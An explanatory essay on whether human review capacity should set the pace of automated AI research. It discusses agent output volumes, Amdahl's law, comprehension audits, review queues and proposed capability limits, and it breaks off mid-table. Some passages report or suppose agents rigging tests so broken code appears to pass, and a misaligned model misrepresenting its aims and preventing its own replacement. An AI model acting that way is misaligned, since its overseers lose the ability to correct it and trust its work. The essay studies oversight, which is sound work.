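# Whether human review capacity should set the pace of automated AI research

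## What human review of AI-produced research is, and how it can limit the pace

In automated AI research, AI agents do most of the research and engineering on AI systems. They write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and, increasingly, choose what to try next. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, such as editing a file or launching a job on a computing cluster, observes what happens, and then picks the next one. In human review, a person examines what the agents produce before anyone merges it into a shared codebase, builds on it or releases it. The reviewer must understand the work well enough to reject it.

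Agents can work in their thousands and around the clock, while the number of people qualified to judge their work grows slowly. Some people therefore expect human review to set the speed of AI research, and some of them want to keep it that way. Review matters for more than productivity because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. If people lose track of how one generation built the next, later generations could inherit a fault that nobody noticed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that organisations would need tools to verify that the work of AI systems is correct and matches human intentions. The usual benchmarks of what a model can do don't show whether oversight can keep pace, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation*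 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements for this and other open questions.

### What the agents do

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and uses them to help build later ones. The company described this practice in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models favorably, and outsiders can check few of the figures.

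In one of its examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the computing runs in which models learn from data. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

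Agents also run experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (The multiple depends heavily on how much slack the starting code contains, so it does not translate into real training runs.)

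In a harder trial, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The trial measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

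The evidence is weakest on choosing the next step. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, and asked Claude for a next step after showing it only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the step from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic selected these moments because the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

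### What a reviewer does with the result

In software work, an agent's output usually reaches a person as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that needs approval before it merges. Automated tests run on the change, and at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer also checks it for bugs and security flaws. An engineer then reads some or all of the change and approves it, rejects it or sends it back. An experimental finding tends to arrive in a less tidy form, as a write-up backed by charts, code and logs, and the reviewer has to decide whether the runs support the claim.

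People use the word "review" for activities that take very different amounts of effort. Suppose an agent reports that a change to a training recipe makes a small model 5% more accurate.

Some review consists of running a check, such as rerunning a script to see whether it gives the same result or running a test suite to see whether it passes. A computer does nearly all of this, so it takes little human time however many results arrive, but a check catches only the faults it was designed to detect. In mathematics that can be almost all of them. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, a person has to confirm little more than that the theorem is the one they wanted. Most machine-learning claims have no such verifier, and sometimes a reviewer cannot even rerun the code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined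 24 published research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% with the seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) or the execution logs that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. That is a small sample of public systems, and companies may keep better records internally.

Reading and judging the work takes a qualified person. The reviewer checks the code to see whether the 5% means what the agent claims. Perhaps some of the test questions leaked into the training data, or the agent tried twenty versions and reported the best one. Rerunning that version with the same seed would reproduce the result without exposing the selection. Ding and colleagues list this kind of after-the-fact selection, along with weak baselines and invented citations, among the reasons a finished manuscript may contain no discovery. Unless something shortens the reading, the reviewer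 hours needed grow with the amount of work to review.

Understanding the work well enough to answer for it takes even more effort. Someone who understands a change can explain why it helps, predict where it will stop helping, say which other parts of the system now depend on it, and repair it without the agent. A reviewer can correctly judge a change to be sound without being able to do any of these things, particularly after approving a hundred changes in a week. In a remark that Anthropic published as an individual view, one employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

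In this dispute, review means at least reading the work and judging it, so seeing only that the tests passed does not count. People disagree about whether review should also require full understanding. The answer affects review capacity, which is the amount of work that the available qualified people can review properly in a given time. An organisation may be able to run checks on a large amount of work, read some of it, and fully understand very little.

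### How much there is to review

Anthropic reported in June that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this multiple "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," because lines of code measure quantity over quality. But quantity still matters for review, since an engineer who spent an hour a day reading changes in 2024 would need eight hours to read eight times as much code with the same care.

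In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (November 2026), Rai reported larger figures from the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September, and the average daily volume per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times that of 2024. A rise from 8 to 45 times within one quarter would be astonishing, and the two numbers may well not be comparable. The June figure covers code merged by the "typical" engineer, while the filing gives an average, which a few people running very many agents could raise. The rise from 80% to 90% has a similar problem. Anthropic explained in June that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, whereas its 80% counted only lines merged to production.

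None of this shows who directs the work. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure aimed at that question in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large portions under close human direction, and none had reached AL5. So a person still supervises the 26%, but the scale doesn't specify whether that person reads the code, understands it, or glances at the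 test results.

Anthropic also monitors its agents, which is different from reviewing their research. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software screens every action before it happens, and a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated examination. About 50 of those reach a human. This monitoring can stop an agent from doing something dangerous, but it was not built to check whether a 5% improvement the agent reports is real.

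### How review can set the speed

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. For example, a project might take 100 days, with 80 for producing the work and 20 for reviewing it. If agents make production 10 times faster, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if production becomes instant, the project can be at most 5 times faster while review still takes 20 days. In general, if review takes a share *r* of the original time and everything else speeds up by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*), which approaches 1/*r* as *s* grows.

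Once production is instant, review sets the speed of the whole process. Halving the review time then doubles the project's pace, while a better coding agent does not speed it up. Anthropic applies this reasoning to itself and says that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

The calculation assumes that the project waits for its reviewers and that they take as long as before. If they start approving changes without reading them, review no longer limits the pace, and the project loses whatever protection the reading gave. The calculation also assumes that review is the slowest step. Experiments need chips and electricity, and Anthropic expects that under full recursive self-improvement the supply of computing power, or the speed of finding more efficient methods, would set the pace.

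Evidence on overall speed fits Amdahl's law but doesn't identify the slow part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that Anthropic develops its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If one part of the work now took almost no time and the whole had only doubled in speed, the remaining parts must have taken about half the original time. Those parts could include review, computing, or deciding what to build. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most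 informative.

There is also no agreed way to calculate how much progress speeds up when staff work faster. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would double overall progress. It disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would take about ten times the gain the company was then observing.

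Anthropic's staffing study of October 2026 is a more direct sign that people are the scarce input. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the study found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. But an agent may be waiting for its next instruction rather than for a review of its last piece of work, and an idle agent matters little if its operator is busy with five others.

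### A prediction and a recommendation

Predicting that human review will set the pace of automated AI research is different from recommending that it should. People often confuse the two claims, though a person can hold either without the other. The recommendation is to adopt a review limit, a deliberate rule that an organisation accepts AI-produced research only as fast as its people can review it.

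An engineering manager might agree that review is now the slowest step and try to remove that bottleneck. Anthropic's June report leans this way when it suggests that spotting and fixing bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill, though the company says elsewhere that it would welcome a verified slowdown across the industry.

Others might want a rule tying the pace of research to review capacity because they expect companies to accept AI-produced work unread. If review were certain to limit the pace by itself, no rule would be needed. Proposals from inside the companies also call for imposed limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a suggestion from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers adopt common limits on measured capability and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour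 has reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." A milestone for understanding is a looser condition than a count of reviewers' hours, but it would also be unnecessary if development already waited for oversight.

Researchers could in principle settle the prediction that human review will limit the pace of AI research by measuring how long changes wait for approval, how many go through unread, and whether the pace rises when reviewers get help. The recommendation that review capacity should set the pace also depends on how much delay a person would accept to avoid faults that nobody has examined.

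Supporters of a review limit think people should accept AI-produced research no faster than they can properly examine it, even if that slows the work. Others reply that checking a result usually takes far less effort than producing it, so a modest number of reviewers can keep up with very productive agents. Advocates of AI-assisted review expect AI systems to find most of the faults and filter the output before a person reads any of it. Some think the argument is moot, because a company or country that slows down for its reviewers will lose ground to rivals that do not.

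## The case for keeping human review as the limit

Mistakes in AI research can end up inside trained models, where they are difficult to undo and sometimes hard to find. A person who approves work without understanding it does little to stop such mistakes, and agents already produce more than people can read. Supporters of a review limit therefore conclude that an organisation should accept agents' work only once people have examined it.

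The steps come from different authors. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how far the output of automated researchers will exceed what people can read, but it concludes that people would need compressed summaries and does not propose a limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) comes closer, proposing that development of a piece of work stop when the people responsible for it cannot explain it. The conclusion also needs two assumptions that the four steps leave out: that the delay does less harm than the faults it prevents would, and that no other check would catch those faults as well as people would.

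### What an unread mistake can cost

An agent may misunderstand what a researcher wanted, leave part of a program unfinished, or rig a test so that broken code appears to pass. In most software, an engineer who finds the fault can fix the problem by correcting the code. In AI research, the faulty code may already have chosen the data that a model learned from, and correcting the code does not change the model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the company may never detect the flaw, and that if it does, it has to train the model again.

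Suppose an agent writes a filter to remove training conversations in which an assistant deceives its user, but the filter works only on English text. The code runs without crashing, and the model trained on the filtered data scores as well as the old one. By the time someone notices that the new model misleads French speakers, researchers have built months of other work on it. A human reviewer might have caught the error by spending an hour reading the filter.

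Lermen describes a worse case, in which a model far more capable than people, with aims its makers did not intend, might misrepresent those aims and prevent its own replacement. A company that discovers a bad model today can go back to an earlier one, retrain, or pause, but it is unclear whether any of these options would remain in Lermen's case. That case depends on abilities that no current system has shown in full. The French example does not depend on them, and it is enough to support the first step of the argument. It is hard to know how often such flaws get through, since the ones nobody notices leave no record.

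Companies use their newest models for research before releasing them, so Bodkin and colleagues argue that rules taking effect at public release miss the risks of automated research. A reviewer who reads a change before it merges can step in much earlier.

### Approval and accountability

In March 2024, leading AI scientists and governance experts met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of things that AI systems should never do. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all Turing Award winners, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) allows an AI system to copy or improve itself only with "explicit human approval and assistance." The rule also covers creating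 new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to agents that help build their successors.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that a company can honour this rule only if the person approving the work understands it and can answer for it. They call approval without comprehension "meaningless." One reason is that someone who can't tell a sound change from an unsound one will approve both. The other is accountability, because when a model misbehaves, somebody should be able to explain which decisions led there and why people made them. An AI reviewer that caught more bugs than any person would help with the first problem, but there would still be nobody to answer for the result. Someone who cares mainly about accountability will therefore want human review even if machines become better reviewers.

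The statement itself requires human approval but does not mention reading, comprehension or pace. A company could comply with its wording by having one executive approve each training run from a two-page summary. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, but lets them meet it with experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, none of which requires a person to read the code. The best support in the text for the stricter reading is a separate rule against AI systems that consistently mislead their designers about whether they could cross one of the other lines. The 24 experts who signed evidently cared whether designers understood their systems, but they agreed only to human approval, so the claim that approval requires understanding needs a separate argument.

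Approval mostly does require the approver to understand the work, at least where a company counts approval as a safeguard. An approver who understands nothing can refuse because a test failed or the budget ran out, but she can't refuse because of a flaw the tests did not cover. How much understanding is needed is more open to argument. Bodkin and colleagues would expect the people responsible, between them, to explain the design, the code and how they arrived at it, but not why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can reliably explain that.

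### How much there is to read

Lermen's estimate starts with 10,000 AI researchers working in parallel. In the recorded talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen traced that number to OpenAI's plans for AI research interns. Each AI researcher writes about 1,000 tokens (chunks of text roughly a word long) a second, so together they write 10 million a second. That is about 860 billion tokens a day, which Lermen rounds to a trillion (10¹²).

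He compares this with 1,000 people who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Together they read 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day over seven days, which he rounds to 100 million. If a word is about one token, the agents produce 10,000 times as much as these people can read.

The gap will probably also grow. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which makes it more than 100 times larger after four years. If the number of agents grows at the same rate and the number of readers stays constant, the ratio of agents to readers rises from 10,000 in September 2026 to about a million in September 2030. More efficient models would raise it further.

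Some of these inputs make the ratio too high and others make it too low. The speed of 1,000 tokens a second comes from NVIDIA's announcement about its Blackwell chips running one particular model, so it is closer to a record than an average. Real agents also spend time waiting for experiments, though Lermen assumes that other agents will use the idle chips. But 10,000 agents is a modest number, since Anthropic alone had about 30,000 running at once on one platform in August. And 250 words a minute is a comfortable speed for reading a novel, but people check code and statistical arguments more slowly. Adjusting these numbers could change the ratio by a factor of ten or more in either direction, but it would remain very large.

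A bigger difficulty is that most of the trillion tokens are scratch work, such as long reasoning, failed fixes and logs, which the agent discards. A review limit would apply only to work that an organisation accepts, so the relevant ratio depends on the share of output accepted. The table varies that share and keeps the rest of Lermen's figures. The last column assumes that careful checking takes ten times as long as ordinary reading.

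| Share of output that people must review | Words to review per day | Multiple of what 1,000 people can read at 250 words a minute | Multiple at 25 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 trillion | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 1 |

The bottom row, which is not an extreme case, describes 10,000 agents that each deliver 1,000 words of finished code or findings a day. A thousand careful full-time reviewers could just about keep up with them. The same agents could therefore produce anywhere from an amount their reviewers can handle to 10,000 times that, depending on what share of their output is finished work, which companies don't publish.

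Figures for merged code give a better idea of the gap. Anthropic has reported that merged code has increased 8-fold since 2024 for the typical engineer and more than 45-fold on average. The average is the right figure for a company's total reading load, because somebody has to read the code that its few heaviest users produce. At 45 times the volume, an hour of daily reading becomes 45 hours. Both figures suggest a gap far smaller than 10,000 but still too large for people to close by reading a little more.

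Reviewers can't ignore the scratch work completely. They need to know how many failed versions lie behind a reported best result, although an automatic log of every run would give them this in a few lines. Someone also has to watch for harmful actions along the way, such as an agent deleting another team's files. Lermen's full ratio is a good measure of that second task. It shows that people cannot watch everything agents do, but they may still be able to review what agents deliver.

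The third step of the argument therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. The amount of accepted work is growing severalfold, perhaps tens of times over, while the number of qualified readers grows slowly. If the accepted share stays constant and computing grows as Lermen projects, even the balanced case in the bottom row becomes a hundredfold shortfall in review capacity by 2030.

### Why volume may defeat reviewers before difficulty does

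Researchers who work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI work that people cannot judge unaided, have mostly worried about work that is too difficult. Bodkin and colleagues argue that quantity will overwhelm human oversight "long before" AI systems produce anything that experts cannot understand. For example, if an engineer's agents make forty changes a day and each takes her an hour to understand, she could understand any one of them, but she would finish less than a quarter before the next day's forty arrived.

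Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff now have no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first one wrote, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. Bodkin and colleagues also measured review in open-source AI projects. About 80% of ordinary pull requests still received a review from another person in mid-2026, the same as in early 2024, but reviewers left roughly half as many comments per line of code.

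This evidence is suggestive, but two people's remarks reveal little about a whole company. Selsam thinks researchers are losing the will to take ownership of the work as well as the ability, so some may have stopped reading by choice. Comments per line might also fall because agents write more routine code that needs no comment. Still, none of these accounts involves an expert who studied a change and failed to understand it, which we would expect to hear about if difficulty had come first.

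The order matters because more time helps reviewers with volume but does little for difficulty. If the engineer gets a week for her forty changes, she can understand all of them, but an extra week may not help her follow a proof if she lacks the mathematics. A review limit is therefore a good remedy only for the kind of failure that Bodkin and colleagues expect first.

They are probably right about most code and about experiments with clear results. They may be wrong about fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success, such as judging whether a safety argument is sound. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI-produced solutions to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may rest on arguments that humans cannot evaluate. A reviewer might be unable to judge even the first such submission. This is a problem for supporters of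 a limit, because extra time helps reviewers most with ordinary code and experiments, which automated tests also handle best.

### Review as a brake on the pace

Supporters can also defend a review limit as a way to slow AI research, with the advantage over some other rules that it tightens automatically as agents produce more. If a company's staff can properly review 1,000 changes a week and agents deliver 2,000, half of them wait. If agents deliver 20,000, 95% wait, and no regulator has had to rewrite the rule. By contrast, the waiting period that Anthropic announced in November 2026 stays at 14 days however much the agents can do once it ends. Business Standard reported that the company will not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models until that period has passed.

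Limiting research to the changes people can review would slow it by less than the share left unreviewed, because a company would review the most promising changes first. If the best 1,000 of the 20,000 contain most of the value, research would lose far less than 95% of its speed.

A review limit also doesn't require forecasting which capabilities will be dangerous, because a company can check now whether a team can explain last week's changes. Safety policies at AI companies usually call for a pause or new safeguards once tests reveal a particular ability, so someone has to name that ability in advance and build a test for it. Participants in Field, Douglas and Krueger's survey of 25 AI researchers, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, doubted that anyone could draw effective red lines for automated AI research. One said that a more concrete red line is also more "decoupled" from the risk people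 worry about.

A review limit treats all work alike, so it delays a script that tidies log files as much as a new training method. It would also allow a team to reach a dangerous capability through a series of changes that the team fully understood. These drawbacks are reasons to keep capability tests alongside the limit.

Finally, supporters say review keeps people's skills in use. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the people overseeing it lose their skills. Someone who reads code every day is more likely to notice when something is wrong with it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI help. Using AI impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and on average did not significantly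 improve their efficiency.

Those experiments studied people learning something new, and experienced engineers may lose less skill. The results also suggest that people keep a skill by doing the work. Anthropic, however, expects that once AI-written code is as good as its staff's, they will stop writing code and only review it. A limit that left people only reviewing code would preserve only part of what they know.

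### The Altman and Brockman proposal

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed a limit that sounds similar. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control," even if its makers align it perfectly. They therefore want AI developers to agree on limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow.

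They favour defining the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the near term, and that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

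This reasoning resembles the case for a review limit. Both treat human understanding as a condition of control, and both would make AI development wait for people even at a commercial cost. OpenAI says it paid such a cost in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

But Altman and Brockman would restrict how capable a model may be, whereas a review limit restricts how much AI-produced work an organisation may accept. Their essay does not mention human review of research. Under their rule, a company that stayed below the next capability threshold could run 100,000 agents and merge all their work without reading it. A review limit would let a company build a system far more intelligent than any person, provided that its staff understood each step they took to build it. Someone worried about both unreviewed work and highly capable systems would therefore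 want both rules.

Tests of monitorability come closest to a limit based on human review, since they concern whether oversight of agents still works. But software can do most of the monitoring, as it already does at Anthropic, so a model could pass such a test while people read almost nothing it produced.

The proposal is also much vaguer than a count of reviewers' hours. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the essay leaves open where the first limit would be set, who would verify it and what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

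### Whether poor reviewers undermine the case

A critic could accept most of this and still doubt that human reviewers are good enough to be worth waiting for. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes to its code, it estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs. The sample is unfair to the engineers because it leaves out the bugs they caught, but it shows that skilled people overlook faults a machine can find.

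Reviewers also grow complacent. Lermen cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on automation, and expects people to double-check less once the first few rounds of output turn out to be correct. False alarms can have the same effect. In his talk, Lermen predicted that after a warning system has been wrong five times in a row, the person in charge will just press OK on the sixth warning. Loss of skill adds to the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, argue that the way companies now build and deploy AI agents helps degrade human oversight.

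Supporters of a limit reply that if people review badly, they should have less to review. Suppose agents deliver 1,000 changes a week, 50 of which contain a serious fault, and reviewers with an hour for each change catch half of the faults. Then 25 faults get through. If agents deliver half as many changes, and reviewers with two hours for each catch three-quarters of the faults, about 6 get through. The share of accepted changes with a serious fault falls from about 2.6% to 1.3%.

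This result depends mostly on the second assumption. If reviewers still catch only half of the faults when they have two hours, about 12 get through and the proportion stays at 2.6%, so the company makes fewer mistakes only because it makes fewer changes.

Extra time should help reviewers who are in a hurry, and they are the main problem today if the volume of work strains review before its difficulty does. Extra time does much less about complacency. A reviewer stops checking carefully because the last two hundred changes were fine, and as agents improve, such runs get longer whatever the pace of research. Someone who has stopped looking for faults won't necessarily use a second hour to look for them. Accountability may work better. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.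 Bodkin and colleagues hope that comprehension audits, in which independent experts question staff about their work, will have this effect, but nobody has tried them yet.

A slower pace could preserve people's skills if the company used the spare time to have them do some of the work by hand, but the limit does not ensure this. Extra time helps least with mistakes that reviewers cannot recognise, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that agents' mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This could happen, for example, if developers correct the mistakes people notice and the rest remain.

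The reply holds for overworked reviewers but mostly fails for inattentive or outmatched ones. It also treats every weakness in human review as a reason to go slower. By that logic, evidence that review does not work at all would be a reason to stop completely, and supporters of the limit could never learn that they had chosen the wrong safeguard. They need to show that people catch more faults when they have more time. A company could test this by planting known faults in a set of changes and having two groups review the same set, one with an hour for each change and the other with a day.

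## How a limit tied to human review would work

A rule that people must review AI-produced work can apply when agents produce the work, when someone merges it into shared code, when others build on it, or when the company releases a product that contains it. The choice of stage matters a lot for errors like the faulty filter from the last section, which removes deceptive conversations only if they are in English.

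Under a limit on production, the company would run no more agents than its reviewers can follow. The limit is simple to enforce, since someone only has to switch agents off, but it also blocks work that nobody would need to read. For example, when an agent tries forty filters and submits the best one, its reviewer only has to read that submission and glance at the log of the other thirty-nine.

A limit on merging is closer to what software teams already do. Most shared codebases can block a change until a named person approves it, so the faulty filter would stay out. But a researcher could still run it from a private copy to prepare training data, and much of what agents produce never enters a codebase. If an agent reports that a filter makes models more honest and the team believes it, that finding shapes their next experiments even if nobody merges the filter.

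A limit on building would cover those cases, because nobody could use an unreviewed script, dataset or finding in further work. This version best fits the argument for a review limit, since mistakes do the most damage when later work builds on them. It is also the hardest to enforce, because software can record which code and data went into a model but not which reports an engineer had in mind when she chose an experiment.

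A limit on release alone would do the least, because a flawed model could help to build its successor before any product was ready.

A company could probably enforce both a limit on merging and a ban on large training runs that use unreviewed code or data. Large runs are hard to hide because someone has to allocate computing power to them, and Bodkin and colleagues expect companies to track what these runs depend on. Neither rule would stop findings from spreading by word of mouth.

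The rule also needs a default for work that reviewers have not reached, which under a review limit is that the work must wait. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the default in one framework for governing frontier AI. The framework requires CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, to test each model before release, but lets the developer release the model if CAISI has not finished by a deadline. The requirement therefore depends on CAISI having enough staff to finish in time.

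### Eight hundred contributions and time for a hundred

Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who each have 10 hours a week for review, and a typical contribution (a code change, dataset or experimental finding) takes 2 hours to review properly. The reviewers can handle 100 contributions a week, but the company's agents produce 800. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. Here V × L is 1,600 hours and C is 200.

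The company can let the surplus wait, turn it away, or accept everything and check a sample. The table assumes that 5% of contributions contain a serious fault and that reviewers catch half of the faults in what they read.

| Policy | Accepted each week | Serious faults among them | What happens to the other 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | about 98 | 2 or 3 | They join a backlog |
| Reject | about 98 | 2 or 3 | The company discards them |
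| Check a random sample of 100 | about 798 | 37 or 38 | The company accepts them unread |

Queueing discards nothing, but the backlog grows by 700 a week. After a year it would hold 36,400 contributions, which is seven years of reading, and most would be useless long before reviewers got through them. *The Final Bottleneck*, a blog post about software engineering, describes open-source projects with such backlogs, including OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 open pull requests. After a while, many pull requests can no longer be merged because the surrounding code has changed, and their senders may have lost interest.

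Rejecting the excess contributions keeps the work under review current, but reviewers or an AI system must choose which 100 to keep. If reviewers spend just 15 minutes screening each of the 800, they use all 200 hours and have none left for review. If an AI system chooses, its mistakes affect which contributions people see.

Checking a sample gives the company eight times as much accepted work and about fifteen times as many serious faults. Sampling alone is hardly a review limit, because the pace no longer depends on the reviewers. It becomes one only if the company must slow down after a bad result in the sample.

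### Limiting what enters review

AI-written submissions threaten to overwhelm patent offices, courts and academic journals. Naito wants these institutions to limit the flow of work into review without judging its content. Each would fix the hours its reviewers spend, say 100 a week, and the reviewers would work through the queue in order. Because the cap is on hours, not items, a submission that is harder than expected leaves time for fewer others, and reviewers don't have to read faster. The queue can still grow without end, so the institution must also restrict what enters it, for example with quotas or a lottery.

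If the review load grows at a compound rate, hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem. Naito calculates that with growth of 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones it by 2.6 years. The company in the example would need 160 reviewers to read everything its agents produce, and 320 a year later if output doubled every year.

Any limit on the number of submissions also encourages people to put more into each one. Naito points to the European Patent Office, which in 2008 began charging extra for long lists of claims (each claim states one thing that a patent protects). Applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, the descriptions have grown longer for two decades. Naito would therefore score each submission on several countable features at once, such as length and number of references.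 People whose submissions score high or exceed their allowance would have to spend time, for example by waiting for hours at an office that checks identity. Naito offers the waiting only to show that such a scheme is possible and does not recommend it, since it would be hard on disabled people and those who live far away.

In Naito's simulations, combining the score with a limit on submissions postponed overload by a median of three years, compared with hiring and training alone. That advantage disappeared if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years, which seems likely because any language model can rewrite a document to fit a formula. The simulations use assumed ranges because nobody has tried the design.

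An AI company has an easier problem than a patent office, because it decides how many agents to run. Naito analyzes only institutions that anyone can submit work to, and suggests that better supervision may be enough where the institution controls its own caseload. The company could give each of 20 teams an allowance of 10 reviewer hours a week. Each team would then choose its own best work, and nobody else would have to read the rest. The allowance should be in hours, because a team allowed five contributions a week would soon have its agents make each one much larger.

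Open-source projects are more like patent offices, since strangers can send them changes. *The Final Bottleneck* describes a project called Pi that automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted contributors. This takes no reviewer time, and it worked well when a known name meant a careful person had written the code. In a company where everyone submits work from the same AI model, a trusted name shows only that a careful person decided to submit it.

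### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues would also check a sample, but a team that failed a comprehension audit would have to stop work on the contribution.

They define a contribution as a meaningful unit of research that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. It might be a finished experiment and its conclusions, a change to a training recipe or a new dataset. A contribution can be any size, and may consist of hundreds of agent runs and many pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, including the parts agents did.

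The process has six stages:

1. **Onboarding.** Auditors with expert-level qualifications learn the company's systems and methods, much as new technical staff would.
2. **Monitoring.** They follow code changes, experiments and upcoming approvals, and look for signs of fading attention, such as people spending less time on agents' output.
3. **Selection.** They have a budget for a certain number of audits. They pick some contributions at random and others because the work is important or looks poorly understood.
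4. **The audit.** They study the contribution before telling the team, and then question its members at short notice for up to about ninety minutes. The team may use AI tools to find and display its work but not to answer.
5. **Response.** The team can ask for corrections to the draft report or appeal to a review board, and the company must fix the problems that the auditors found.
6. **Strategic updates.** The auditors look for trends across many audits, refine the grading standards and report to the company's leaders.

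The required depth of understanding depends on the subject.

| Depth | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
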